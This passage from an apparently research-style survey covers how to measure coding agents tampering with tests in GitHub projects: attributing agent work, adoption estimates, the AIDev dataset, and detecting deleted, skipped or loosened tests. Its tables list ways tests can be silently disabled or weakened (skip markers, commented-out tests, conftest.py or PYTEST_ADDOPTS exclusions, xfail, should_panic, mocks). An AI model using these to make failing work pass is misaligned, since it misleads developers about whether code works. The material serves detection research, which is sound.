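The rules rarely mistake human work for an agent's. Robbes and colleagues sampled about 400 each of the files, commits and pull requests that their rules had flagged, and two people checked each one. They found no outright false positives among the files, eight among the commits and one among the pull requests. Another 15 files and 19 commits were borderline, mostly because they involved automated code review more than coding. All the samples came from projects with traces in both files and commits, where supporting evidence is easiest to find, so the error rate may be higher elsewhere. The check also measures only precision, since it sampled only flagged changes and can't show how much agent work the rules miss.

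Precision in this sense measures only whether an agent took part, but a study of test tampering also needs to know whether the agent made the change to the tests. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix the discount function, and it does so correctly. The developer then manually marks an unrelated failing test as skipped and asks the agent to commit everything. The commit has a co-author line and a new skip marker, so a researcher would probably attribute the skip to the agent. The opposite mistake can happen if the agent skips the test and the developer commits the result by hand without a co-author line.

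Labelling a whole pull request as an agent's makes it more likely that a developer's changes will be counted as the agent's. When Codex opens a pull request through a developer's account, its commits and the developer's later ones have the same author. Robbes and colleagues attribute all of these commits to the agent and acknowledge that some may be the developer's follow-up work. It is therefore safer to call a pull request with at least one trace of an agent "agent-supported" than "agent-written". Attributing individual lines requires records made during the work, such as the session logs in SWE-chat. Researchers can also use more than one category of agent involvement, as a study of 391 Java repositories does with its two-tier classification.

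Rewritten history adds to the uncertainty. Many projects "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which combines all of its commits into one. If an agent made one of five commits and a person made the other four, the main branch contains a single commit that counts as AI-assisted under the rules. Robbes and colleagues accept this because ignoring squashed pull requests would lose too much agent work. Squashing also removes intermediate steps, so if one commit deleted a test and a later one restored it, the main branch shows no sign of the deletion. Rebasing, which replays commits on top of a newer version of the project, gives each commit a new identifier, so a program that matches commits to pull requests by identifier alone will miss them. Maintainers sometimes copy in a pull request's changes by hand, and Robbes and colleagues cannot detect those merges.

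Even a correct label usually doesn't identify the model. Copilot can run models from several companies, and its traces don't record which one made a change. Aider does name the model in its commits, and Claude Code is probably running one of Anthropic's. Cheating rates on benchmarks differ a great deal between models, so a tampering rate for "Copilot" would be an average over an unknown mixture.

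### Agent work without a trace

Missing traces are probably a larger problem than false ones. Some developers let an agent edit files but check the work and make the commits themselves. Others turn the traces off. Claude Code has a setting that removes its co-author line, and Codex lets users change its branch prefix. Robbes and colleagues found instruction files with rules against agents signing commits, and in their adoption study they describe a developer who set up an automatic job to remove the labels Codex adds.

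Configuration files can reveal some of these hidden users, though less and less precisely. One in five projects with agent files kept all of them out of the repository by listing them in `.gitignore`, which tells Git what to leave out. The list is public, so Robbes and colleagues search it too. Other developers keep their agent's settings in a separate personal repository, where a search of the project won't find them.

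The rules also go out of date. `AGENTS.md` was once a sign of Codex, but dozens of agents now read it, so it shows only that a project uses some agent. Cursor moved its instructions from a single `.cursorrules` file to a `.cursor` folder, and Claude Code's normal workflow did not include pull requests until 29 September 2025. A researcher who applies the same rules to several years of history could mistake a change in an agent's defaults for a change in how much people use it. Robbes and colleagues have started a shared list of rules that gives the period when each is valid.

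Aider recommends putting its instructions in a file called `CONVENTIONS.md`, but many projects use that name for guidance to human developers. Robbes and colleagues did not treat the file as evidence of agent use because they thought the false matches would do more harm than missing some of Aider's users. They suggest other signs of unmarked agent work, such as unusually thorough commit messages, emojis or a sudden rise in the rate of commits. These might help, but they would need testing on known cases, and people may pick up the same habits from the tools they use.

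### How many projects use agents

On 21 February 2026, Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% had adopted them. To exclude toy projects, they required at least 10 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. They also left out forks (copies of other projects) and projects with no recent activity.

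The lower figure counts only projects with visible signs of agent use. Agent files, or mentions of them in `.gitignore`, appeared in 15,467 projects. Another 12,951 had no such files but had traces of agents in their commits or pull requests, for a total of 28,418.

The higher figure tries to include projects with no visible trace at all. Of the 15,467 projects with agent files, only 61.03% also had traces in their commits or pull requests. If agent-using projects without files leave such traces at the same rate, the 12,951 visible ones represent about 21,220:

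$$15{,}467 + \frac{12{,}951}{0.6103} \approx 36{,}687$$

That is 28.66% of the sample. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation, and it could be too low or too high. Developers who keep agent files out of a repository may also be more likely to turn off signatures, in which case even the higher figure is too low. But some projects with agent files may have no commit traces because they tried an agent once and gave up, in which case the calculation adds too many hidden adopters. Robbes and colleagues think an undercount is more likely. They examined 500 projects whose share of AI-assisted commits had fallen to zero and found that half had added or edited an agent file afterwards, which a project that had abandoned agents would have little reason to do.

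Adoption has risen since. The group's estimate for the end of May 2026 was 31.63% to 38.23%. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that adoption was already 71.83% to 76.15% in April among 12,794 projects created after late August 2025. New projects that adopt agents also use them more heavily. Among projects with agent files, 41.2% of the new ones had traces in more than a fifth of their commits, compared with 21.1% of the older ones. Yet the rules found no AI-assisted commits in 23.0% of the new projects with agent files, and the authors suspect hidden use in at least some of these.

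These figures measure how many projects have adopted agents, not how much of the code agents write. A project counts as an adopter whether an agent made one commit or nearly all of them. Even so, they show that a researcher can no longer assume an unmarked commit is a person's unaided work, especially in a new project.

### AIDev

Most researchers who want examples of agent work don't run such a search themselves, because a large public dataset, AIDev, already exists. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a version with 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 repositories, collected up to 1 August 2025. For most pull requests, the dataset has only basic information such as the title, description and dates. Searching for test tampering requires the edits themselves, which are available for a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100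 stars. The subset also includes reviews, comments and linked issues. Its pull requests date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, according to Russo.

The dataset depends on one or two traces per agent. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, give the searches behind the first version, which stopped at 22 June 2025:

| Agent | What the search looked for | Pull requests found | In repositories with at least 500 stars |
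|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Branch beginning `codex/` | 411,621 | 2,686 |
| Devin | Devin's bot account | 24,893 | 2,729 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch beginning `copilot/`, opened by Copilot's account | 16,531 | 1,462 |
| Cursor | Branch beginning `cursor/` | 1,981 | 144 |
| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 1,509 | 101 |
| Total | | 456,535 | 7,122 |

Codex opened 90% of the pull requests in that version of AIDev, although OpenAI had released it only five weeks before the collection ended. An average over all of them would mostly reflect Codex. In the more popular repositories, its share falls to 38%, slightly below Devin's, so the star threshold changes the mix of agents as well as the kind of project. Any overall tampering rate from AIDev would need to be accompanied by a separate rate for each agent.

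The mix of agents in AIDev also differs greatly from the mix that projects use. In the February 2026 adoption study, traces of Copilot appeared in 13,890 projects and those of Claude Code in 12,053. Robbes and colleagues put Codex third, at roughly 6,000, after assigning it most of the projects that have only an `AGENTS.md` file. Part of the difference comes from the eight months between the two collections, and part from counting projects instead of pull requests. But Claude Code mostly worked through commits in mid-2025, so a dataset of pull requests necessarily missed most of its work.

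AIDev also contains only changes made before August 2025, and the agents and models in use have changed greatly since then. A tampering rate from AIDev would describe the agents of early and mid-2025, which may have tampered more or less often than those of late 2026. The star threshold excludes most small and personal projects, where developers may be more willing to let an agent work unsupervised. Like all public data, AIDev leaves out companies' private repositories, where Robbes and colleagues expect heavier agent use because employers pay for it.

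AIDev contains only agent-supported pull requests, so researchers who want to compare them with human work have to assemble the human group themselves. Li and colleagues took 6,628 other pull requests from the same popular repositories and treated them as human. Russo went further and removed accounts that GitHub marks as bots, known automation accounts, and accounts whose names end in "[bot]" or match the agents. He still describes the human label as "an inference by exclusion", because a person may have used an assistant that left no trace.

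### How mislabelled changes affect a comparison

Counting agents' unmarked changes as human usually makes agents and people look more alike than they are. Suppose a set of repositories contains 6,000 changes by people and 4,000 by agents, and half of the agents' changes have a trace showing that an agent made them. Suppose also, using invented rates, that people tamper with tests in 0.5% of their changes and agents in 2%.

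| Group | Changes | Cases of tampering | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent changes with a trace | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% |
| Agent changes without a trace | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% |
| Human changes | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% |
| Everything without a trace, labelled "human" | 8,000 | 70 | 0.875% |

A researcher sees only the first and last rows. The true difference is 1.5 percentage points, but the measured difference is 2.0 − 0.875 = 1.125 percentage points. The error in the ratio is proportionally larger. Agents in this example tamper four times as often as people, but their measured rate is only about 2.3 times as high.

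In general, let *a* be the agents' true rate, *h* the human rate, and *u* the share of the "human" group that is really agent work. The measured human rate is then (1 − *u*)*h* + *ua*, and subtracting it from *a* gives

$$\text{measured difference} = (1 - u)(a - h)$$

Here *u* is 2,000 out of 8,000, or 0.25, so the measured difference is a quarter smaller than the true one. If a share *v* of the "agent" group is really human work, the factor becomes 1 − *u* − *v*. With *v* at 0.1, the measured difference would fall to 0.975 points. Collecting more changes would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

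Dividing the measured difference by 1 − *u* would give the true difference, but nobody has measured *u*. The adoption study's figure of 61.03% can't be used for *u* because it is a share of projects, not changes. For now, researchers can only try several values. A measured difference of 1.125 points would mean a true difference of 1.25 points if *u* were 0.1, and 1.875 points if it were 0.4.

The same effect probably occurs in published comparisons. Robbes and colleagues found that the median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines and the median human commit added 11. They argue that the real gap is likely larger because undetected agent commits count as human. To limit the problem, they compared commits only within projects that had both agent files and agent traces in their commits. Someone in each of those projects had kept signatures enabled at least some of the time, though another contributor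 may have turned them off.

The formula assumes that agents tamper equally often whether or not they leave a trace, and that may well be false. A developer who reviews an agent's work and commits it by hand would probably catch some of the tampering. If the unmarked agent changes in the example had a tampering rate of only 0.2%, the "human" group would have 34 cases, or 0.425%, and the measured difference would be 1.575 points. The true rate for all agent changes would be 1.1%, only 0.6 points above the true human rate. But developers may hide traces because they expect maintainers to object to agent work, and those developers may review it less carefully. If the unmarked rate were 6%, the "human" group's rate would rise to 1.875% and the measured difference would fall to 0.125 points, although agents as a whole would be tampering eight times as often as people.

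For other kinds of comparison, even the usual direction of the error is uncertain. Russo studied how much the time to resolve pull requests varies between repositories, and whether it varies more for agents than for people. Undetected agent work could bias that result in either direction, depending on which repositories it is concentrated in.

Using older changes can give a cleaner human group. An early run of the adoption study that included 2024 found very little agent use that year, so human commits from before 2025 should contain few hidden agent changes. But the two groups then come from different periods, and a project's tests, contributors and review habits may have changed in between.

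## Finding deleted and skipped tests in a diff

A researcher has to find which of the agents' changes removed an existing test or stopped it from running. A program can do most of this without information about how the software should behave. It lists the tests before and after each change, matches them, and flags any earlier test that has no match or has gained a skip marker. Many of the flagged changes will be legitimate, because people delete and disable tests for many good reasons.

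### Choosing the two versions

For a single commit, the two versions to compare are the commit and its parent. Pull requests need more care because the main branch can change while a pull request is open. Suppose an agent opens a pull request on Monday, a developer deletes ten tests from the main branch on Tuesday, and a maintainer merges the pull request on Wednesday. GitHub gives Monday's version as the base of the pull request. Comparing that base with Wednesday's merged version will wrongly attribute all ten deletions to the agent.

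In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) studied 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. They avoided this error by comparing the target branch immediately before and after each merge. The "after" version is the merge commit that GitHub records. If the project made an ordinary merge or squashed the pull request, the "before" version is that commit's first parent. If the project rebased a pull request of *N* commits, it is *N* commits before the "after" version.

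This comparison gives the net effect of a pull request, so it doesn't count a scratch test that the agent adds in one commit and deletes in the next. But it leaves out pull requests that reviewers rejected, some perhaps because they noticed tampering. For those, a researcher can compare the tip of the agent's branch with the commit where it split from the main branch.

### Identifying the test files

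The usual way to find test files is by name. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, applied three patterns to the pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| A folder or file named `test`, `tests`, `testing` or `cypress` | `src/tests/cart.py` |
| `test` or `spec` as a separate word in a name | `test_math.py`, `user.spec.ts` |
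| `Test` or `Spec` at the end of a name | `UserTest.java`, `LoginSpec.go` |

The second pattern requires a separator on both sides of the word, which excludes files such as `contest.py` but also some that matter. None of the three patterns matches a file called `cart.js` in a `__tests__` folder, a common arrangement in JavaScript projects. They also miss `conftest.py`, which holds shared settings for pytest, unless it sits inside a test folder. Haque and colleagues sampled pull requests that AIDev labels as testing work but in which they had found no test file. In about a third, the naming patterns had missed test files. The rest changed only documentation or configuration, or no files at all.

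Their definition of a test pull request is also unsuitable for studying deletion. It requires the pull request to add or modify a test file, so one that only deletes test files doesn't count.

File contents can help identify tests when filenames are not enough. Milanese and colleagues check a file's path, its imports of testing libraries, and keywords such as assertions and test annotations. They count a file as a test file if it is in a standard test folder or passes two of the three checks. Contents matter even more in Rust, where developers usually put unit tests in the same file as the code, so a search by filename would miss nearly all of them.

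### Matching tests between the versions

The next step is to parse each test file into a syntax tree, in which every function and statement is a separate node. A program can then list the tests by signature, which consists of the file or class, the name and any parameters. In Java, a test is typically a method with an `@Test` annotation or a name that starts with `test`. The program pairs tests that have the same signature in both versions, and any unpaired test may have been deleted or added.

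Many of the leftovers are tests that someone moved or renamed. In this diff, a developer has tidied up two test files:

```diff
--- a/tests/test_cart.py
+++ b/tests/test_cart.py
-def test_discount():
-    assert discount(200, 10) == 180
-
 def test_total():
     assert total([5, 7]) == 12
--- a/tests/test_discount.py
+++ b/tests/test_discount.py
 def test_no_discount():
     assert discount(200, 0) == 200
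+
+def test_ten_percent():
+    assert discount(200, 10) == 180
```

Counting removed lines that begin with `def test_` gives one deleted test. A syntax-tree comparison first matches `test_total` and `test_no_discount` by name across the two versions. That leaves `test_discount` in the old version and `test_ten_percent` in the new one. Their bodies are identical, so the program records one moved and renamed test and no deletions.

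If an agent had also changed 180 to 190 during the move, a rule that requires identical test bodies would report a deletion and an unrelated addition. A more tolerant rule would pair the two tests, and the check for loosened assertions could then examine the changed value. But short tests often look alike, so a rule that is too tolerant may pair a deleted test with a new one that checks something else.

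Bhatta and colleagues measured how much moves and renames matter. They searched 449,592 commits in seven Java projects for test methods that were missing from the later version. They then filtered the results with RefactoringMiner, a tool that recognises moved, renamed and restructured code, and two people reviewed what remained.

| Stage | Apparent deletions left |
|---|---|
| Test methods missing from the later version | 32,871 |
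| After RefactoringMiner removed 5,230 | 27,641 |
| After the two reviewers removed another 3,210 | 24,431 |

The unfiltered count is about a third too high. RefactoringMiner made no mistakes in a sample of 200 tests it removed from the count, but it found only 62% of the moved and restructured tests that either it or the reviewers found. The ones it missed included tests that developers had both moved and renamed, and tests whose contents they had merged into another test. The manual review took nearly six weeks, so a study of many thousands of repositories would have to review a sample and estimate the remaining error.

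### Deletions that the code change forces

If a change removes a function, such as `discount`, the function's test has to be deleted too. To recognise such cases, a program lists the production functions (those outside the tests) that the change removed and the functions that each deleted test called. If the two lists overlap, the test probably had to be deleted.

Developers sometimes delete a test in a later commit than the code it tested. Among the obsolete tests that Bhatta and colleagues found had outlived their code, the median delay before deletion was one day and the longest was 31 days. Besides looking at the current commit, the program should therefore check whether the functions that the test called still existed just before the deletion.

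An overlap does not always justify deleting a whole test. If a test calls five functions and only one was removed, the developer could have kept the checks on the other four. Similarly, if an agent renames `discount` to `apply_discount` and deletes its test, the old function appears to have been removed, but the agent had no need to delete the test. Rename detection therefore has to cover the production code as well as the tests.

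Milanese and colleagues use a broader link, connecting a test to the production code if it calls any method that the pull request added, deleted or modified, either directly or through a helper method. This suits their question of whether tests and code change together, but such a link isn't enough to justify deleting a test. An agent that modifies a function and deletes its test may have deleted the test because it kept failing, so those deletions should be reviewed first. The method also misses some links because it identifies calls from the source code alone. This is probably a bigger problem in languages such as Python, where more calls are resolved only when the program runs.

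### Searching for skip markers

A skipped test stays in the file, so the program has to look for markers on tests that it has already paired. These are the main ones in six common test frameworks:

| Framework | Unconditional skip | Conditional skip | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| pytest (Python) | `@pytest.mark.skip`, `pytest.skip()` | `@pytest.mark.skipif`, `pytest.importorskip()` | `@pytest.mark.xfail` |
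| unittest (Python) | `@unittest.skip`, `self.skipTest()` | `@unittest.skipIf`, `@unittest.skipUnless` | `@unittest.expectedFailure` |
| JUnit (Java) | `@Disabled`, or `@Ignore` in version 4 | `@DisabledOnOs`, `@EnabledIf`, `assumeTrue()` | None built in |
| Jest (JavaScript) | `test.skip`, `xtest`, `xit`, `describe.skip` | None built in | `test.failing` |
| Go | `t.Skip()`, `t.SkipNow()` | `t.Skip()` inside an `if`, `//go:build` | None built in |
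| Rust | `#[ignore]` | `#[cfg_attr(..., ignore)]` | `#[should_panic]`, in effect |

An unconditional skip turns a test off everywhere, while a conditional skip turns it off only in some circumstances, such as on Windows or when a library is missing. Conditional skips are more often legitimate, but the condition still needs checking because `skipif(True)` always skips the test. Calls such as `t.Skip()` can be conditional or unconditional depending on the code around them, which is another reason to parse the file instead of searching its lines.

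A test with an expected-failure marker still runs, but its failure doesn't fail the suite. By default, pytest also accepts a pass, so a test marked `xfail` can't fail the suite whatever its result. In unittest and Jest, an unexpected pass counts as a failure, so a correct repair would make the suite fail until someone removed the marker. Rust's `#[should_panic]` is meant for testing code that should panic on bad input, but a failed assertion also panics, so adding the attribute to a failing test makes it pass.

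Some new skip and expected-failure markers don't weaken a test suite, because in test-driven development people write tests before the code and mark them this way until the code is ready. *Unit Testing, Model Validation, and Biological Simulation* (2015) describes how the OpenWorm project, which simulates a worm, adds checks on scientific data before adding the data, and skips them until then. *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (2022) discusses markers made for this purpose, including `@PendingFeature` in the Spock framework. A detector should therefore flag a skip only if the test was active in the earlier version.

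### What a marker search misses

An agent can also stop a test from running, or from checking anything, without using any of these markers:

| Change | In the diff | In the list of tests that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Comments out the test | The same lines, now as comments | Test missing |
| Renames `test_discount` to `check_discount` | One changed name | Test missing |
| Removes `@Test` from a JUnit method | One removed annotation | Test missing |
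| Adds `test.only` to another test in a Jest file | One changed word | Other tests in the file missing |
| Removes a row of inputs from a parametrised test | One removed line of data | One case missing |
| Excludes a folder in the runner's settings | No change to any test file | Whole folder missing |
| Returns before the first assertion | One added `return` | Test still passes |

Better parsing can find several of these. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, built a detector for Java that finds removed `@Test` annotations and commented-out tests as well as the usual markers. A method without `@Test` may be a helper, so the detector treats it as disabled only if an earlier or later version has the annotation. For commented-out tests, it searches comments for `@Test` followed by a valid method header and a complete body. The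 researchers checked 364 changes that the detector had flagged as disabling tests, and it was right about 98% of them. One source of false alarms was projects switching test frameworks, which moves annotations without disabling anything. The researchers could not measure how many commented-out tests the detector missed.

Some disabled tests are even harder to find by searching. Chromium's developer guide, *On disabling tests*, describes C++ tests that the compiler leaves out in certain configurations. Only someone who parses the source code would know that such a test exists and is disabled.

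Finding changes to settings requires searching outside the test files. *FrogNano* puts these changes in a separate category from weakened test files and lists several places to look, including `sitecustomize.py`, which Python runs automatically when it starts, and `PYTEST_ADDOPTS`, an environment variable that adds options to every pytest command. If the agent sets that variable only in its own terminal, the repository has no record of it.

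Continuous integration files can exclude tests too. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) examined 8,031 agent pull requests that touched files in YAML, a common format for settings. Continuous integration files made up 3.25% of the agents' changes, and nearly all of those were for GitHub's own service. With so small a share, reading every such edit would probably add little work to a study that already reads test changes. Ghaleb doesn't report how many of the edits excluded tests.

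### Comparing the tests that ran

A more general method is to run the suite on both versions and compare the names of the tests that the runner executed. Call these sets *R*. The tests to investigate are

$$M = R_{\text{before}} \setminus R_{\text{after}}$$

*M* contains every test that ran before the change but not after it. Removing moves, renames and forced deletions from *M* leaves the flagged tests. The method doesn't depend on how the agent stopped a test, so it catches every case in the table above except the last. The "before" set includes both passing and failing tests, because the agent's own code may have broken a test that passed at the start.

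*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario in which comparing test counts exposes a hidden exclusion. A colleague had edited `conftest.py` so that pytest silently dropped one failing test. GPT-6 Astra reviewed the branch, ran the suite and pointed out that 12 tests had passed but the suite contained 13. The work log recorded 12 passes and one failure before the edit, and 12 passes after it. The colleague said the exclusion was meant to keep the test output readable until a later release.

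Comparing test totals before and after a change is a useful quick check. *Coverage-Based Debloating for Java Bytecode* (2020), a study of removing unused code from libraries, excluded any library whose number of executed tests had changed. But the total stays the same if an agent drops one test and adds another, and agents often add tests, so the comparison has to use test names.

The two runs must use the same machine configuration, or conditional skips will produce differences the agent didn't cause. Each run should also use the continuous integration command from its own version of the project. If a workflow file now excludes a folder but the researcher runs plain `pytest`, the excluded tests will still run and the lists will match.

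Early returns need a different check, because the test still runs and passes. *RTj* (2019) describes a tool that finds "rotten green" tests, which pass without executing some or all of their assertions. The tool found 427 in open-source Java projects. In 253 of them, the assertion depended on a condition. In one test from the Flink project, for example, the assertions were inside an `if` whose condition was always false. Another 48 were in a "skip" category. These were existing tests written by human developers, so a study of agents would have to look for tests that became rotten in the agent's change.

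The main obstacle is getting old versions to run. Milanese and colleagues could build only 95 of their 391 repositories, even though they had chosen Java partly because its build tools are standardised. Using saved logs from continuous integration would avoid rebuilding, but projects don't keep them indefinitely. Mozilla, for example, kept its logs for twelve months, according to *Understanding Flaky Tests* (Eck, Palomba and colleagues, 2019).

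Even where logs exist, a test's absence from one run is weak evidence that it was deleted or disabled, since some projects run their slower tests only at night or before a release. *Do System Test Cases Grow Old?* (2013) treats a test as dead only when it has not run for a chosen grace period. Syntax-tree matching is therefore the practical choice for a large sample. Running the tests before and after each change in a smaller sample would show how many deleted or skipped tests the matching misses.

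### Why developers delete tests

Bhatta and colleagues found that developers deleted tests in 0.47% of all commits, ranging from 0.33% in JFreeChart to 3.25% in Commons Math. Most of these commits removed only one or two tests, but a few removed hundreds or thousands, which raised the mean to 11. For 83.2% of the deleted tests, developers deleted the whole test class. A count of deleted tests would mostly reflect these large deletions, so counting the commits or pull requests that delete tests is more informative for detecting tampering.

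Pinto and colleagues sorted 2,541 apparent deletions by running each old test on the new version of the program:

| Result of the old test on the new program | Deletions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 1,482 | 58.3% |
| Passed | 947 | 37.3% |
| Ran and failed | 112 | 4.4% |

Deleted tests that no longer compile have usually lost the code they checked. Most of the deleted tests that still pass had probably been moved or renamed. Removing them left branch coverage unchanged in 75.2% of cases, and a check of ten examples also supported this explanation. Moved tests help explain why Pinto and colleagues counted 400 deletions in the Gson library up to 2011, while Bhatta and colleagues, who filtered out moved tests, found only 260 over a longer period.

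Tampering by deletion would mostly appear among the deleted tests that ran and failed, since an agent has no reason to delete a test that passes. This group is small, and the ones that Pinto and colleagues checked were all obsolete. Bhatta and colleagues also found almost no failing tests among the deletions, but they ran each deleted test on the version before the deletion. Their method would therefore miss the most worrying kind of deletion, in which a developer breaks a function and deletes its test in the same commit. The test would still pass on the earlier version, so they would class it as redundant. A study of agents should run the old test on the new code, as Pinto and colleagues did.

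### Why developers disable tests

Kim and colleagues found 3,111 changes that disabled a test or a test class in 15 large Java projects between 2015 and 2020. They occurred in 949 of about 122,000 commits, or 0.8%. The researchers then read the code, commit messages and bug reports for a sample, and their published counts by reason add up to 327:

| Reason for disabling the test | Cases | Share |
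|---|---|---|
| Bug that developers were still fixing | 81 | 24.8% |
| New or improved feature not yet complete | 62 | 19.0% |
| Flaky test | 42 | 12.8% |
| No explanation found | 32 | 9.8% |
| Test needs manual set-up | 24 | 7.3% |
| Problem with an external dependency | 21 | 6.4% |
| Test design, such as duplicated tests | 16 | 4.9% |
| Too expensive to run every time | 13 | 4.0% |
| Feature being withdrawn | 12 | 3.7% |
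| Failure that developers decided not to fix | 7 | 2.1% |
| Other | 17 | 5.2% |

Flakiness explains only about one in eight cases of test disabling in this sample, roughly half as many as unfixed bugs, despite its reputation as the main reason for disabling tests. Still, in a survey of 121 developers by Eck and colleagues, 79% called flaky tests a moderate to serious problem and 40% dealt with them at least weekly. Eck and colleagues also asked Mozilla developers about flaky tests they had fixed. When the cause was the timing of parallel operations, 34% of the fixes required looking at the production code, which suggests that the fault was sometimes in the software.

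People also disable tests to hide real failures. In 88 of the 327 cases (27%), the reason was an unfixed bug or a failure that developers had decided not to fix. In most of these, the test was apparently sound and the software was wrong, so the same edit by an agent without permission would be tampering. Anyone comparing agents with people from commits alone should therefore not assume that the human rate is near zero.

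Nor do people reliably turn the tests back on. Kim and colleagues followed 3,017 disabled tests to the end of their study period:

| Outcome | Share | Median time disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Still disabled | 41% | 793 days |
| Re-enabled | 30% | 39 days |
| Deleted | 28% | 92 days |

A skip that lasts several months is weak evidence of tampering, because many skips added by humans last for years. A detector may also double-count a test that is skipped and later deleted. The test stopped running when it was skipped, so the detector should record the skip and ignore the deletion.

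There seems to be no published count of how often agents add skip markers to existing tests in real repositories. Milanese and colleagues found that agent-supported pull requests delete tests less often than human ones in the same projects, but an agent that rarely deletes tests might still skip them.

The nearest evidence is *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of AIDev by the same group. It compared 6,582 agent-supported pull requests with 3,122 human ones and found only negligible differences in test smells, which are signs of poor test design. Some catalogues of test smells include disabled tests, but a count of smells doesn't show whether a disabled test was active before the change, so it can't tell us how many working tests agents switched off.

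## Finding loosened assertions

A loosened assertion is harder to find than a deleted or skipped test. The test keeps its name, still runs and now passes, so comparing the tests that ran before and after the change doesn't reveal it. There is also no skip marker to search for. A detector has to determine which results the old assertion accepted and whether the new one accepts more. It also has to distinguish loosened assertions from legitimate edits, because developers often rewrite assertions when the code changes.

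### When one assertion is looser than another

Assertion *A* is looser than assertion *B* if every result that passes *B* also passes *A*, and at least one result passes only *A*. If Acc is the set of results that an assertion accepts, this means

$$\text{Acc}(B) \subsetneq \text{Acc}(A)$$

Suppose a test expects a total of 180 after ten percent off 200, and a broken function returns 190. Each of these edits loosens a check:

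| Edit | Old check | New check | A result that only the new check accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality becomes a non-null check | `total == 180` | `total is not None` | 190 |
| Wider numeric tolerance | `total == approx(180, abs=0.01)` | `total == approx(180, abs=10)` | 190 |
| Broader exception type | `raises(ValueError)` | `raises(Exception)` | A `TypeError` |
| Assertion removed | `total == 180` | None | 190 |

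Tolerances can be harder to compare than the table suggests. A larger `abs` is looser in pytest's `approx`, but a larger `places` is stricter in unittest's `assertAlmostEqual`, because it counts decimal places. NumPy's `assert_allclose` combines two tolerances and accepts a number if

$$|\text{actual} - \text{expected}| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol} \times |\text{expected}|$$

An edit that raises `atol` from 0 to 1.5 and lowers `rtol` from 0.01 to 0 can loosen or tighten a check, depending on the expected value. If the expected value is 100, the permitted error rises from 1 to 1.5, but if it is 180, the permitted error falls from 1.8 to 1.5. Similarly, to tell whether one of a project's own exceptions is broader than another, a detector has to read the project's definitions of them.

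A result must pass every assertion in a test, so the comparison has to cover all of them together. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) defines a closely related ordering called power. For a given program and set of tests, one oracle is at least as powerful as another if it catches every fault the other catches. Removing an assertion can lower an oracle's power or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. For example, deleting `total is not None` from a test that also asserts `total == 180` leaves the power unchanged.

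Loosening an assertion usually weakens the test suite, but not if another test still rejects the newly allowed results or if those results are acceptable. Staats and colleagues give the example of an oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, although that is accurate enough for the application. Widening the tolerance would fix this test.

### Edits that the ordering cannot rank

The ordering is only partial, so for some pairs of assertions neither is looser than the other. The most important example is a changed expected value. No result satisfies both `total == 180` and `total == 190`. If 180 was right, changing it to 190 still weakens the suite, because a broken function that returns 190 now passes. The power ordering doesn't cover this case either, because Staats and colleagues compare only oracles that accept every correct result, and a test that requires 190 rejects the correct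 one.

A detector therefore needs a separate category for conflicting assertions. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma et al., 2026) counts two assertions as conflicting when the input and setup are the same but the old and new assertions cannot both be true. The paper uses this definition to keep fixes whose tests contradict the project's existing ones out of a benchmark of real bugs. Three language models checked each candidate fix against written instructions, and all three had to accept it. The instructions list several kinds of conflict, including a new expected value, an unrelated exception type, and a test that used to expect an error but now expects an empty list.

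This definition doesn't cover loosening. A total of 180 satisfies both `total == 180` and `total is not None`, so replacing the first with the second doesn't count as a conflict. The instructions also permit deleted tests and new skip markers. A tampering detector could use the definition, but it would also have to look for loosened assertions.

Lieret and colleagues also count changed values in snapshot files as conflicts, but a detector that checks only source code will miss them because the test code stays the same.

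Mocks cause a different problem. A mock is a stand-in that a test uses in place of a real object, such as a database or a price list. In this diff, the assertion has not changed:

```diff
 def test_total_with_discount():
-    prices = PriceList.load("prices.csv")
+    prices = Mock()
+    prices.lookup.return_value = 200
     assert Cart(prices).total("hat", percent=10) == 180
```

The assertion accepts the same result as before, but the test no longer uses the real price list, so it can't catch a bug in the code that loads prices. But the new test doesn't depend on an outside file, and a mock can support extra checks, such as whether the cart looked up the price exactly once. The old and new tests may each catch faults that the other misses.

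Which of two oracles is better at catching faults can depend on the test's inputs. Staats and colleagues describe a program that sets *x* if its input is true and *y* if it is false, and assigns the wrong value in both cases. A check on *x* catches the fault only when the input is true, and a check on *y* only when it is false. If an edit changes a test's inputs or setup along with its assertion, comparing the old and new assertions alone doesn't show which version of the test is stronger.

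Checks can also move into a helper function. An agent might replace four assertions with `check_receipt(receipt)`, which could be stricter than the original four, looser, or empty. If the detector can find the helper, it can substitute the helper's assertions for the call and compare them as usual. It should also look for edits to existing helpers, because loosening a helper loosens every test that calls it, even if none of those tests appear in the diff.

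### Pairing old and new assertions

The detector starts with the tests that exist in both versions, which it finds using the same syntax-tree matching that finds deleted tests. It extracts each test's assertions and pairs every old assertion with the new one that checks the same thing. Position in the diff is a poor guide to which assertions match. Lieret and colleagues warn that a removed line next to an added line isn't necessarily a rewrite, because diffs mix unrelated edits. They instruct the model to confirm that the test function, arguments and setup are the same before it compares expected values, and not to speculate if the diff shows too little context.

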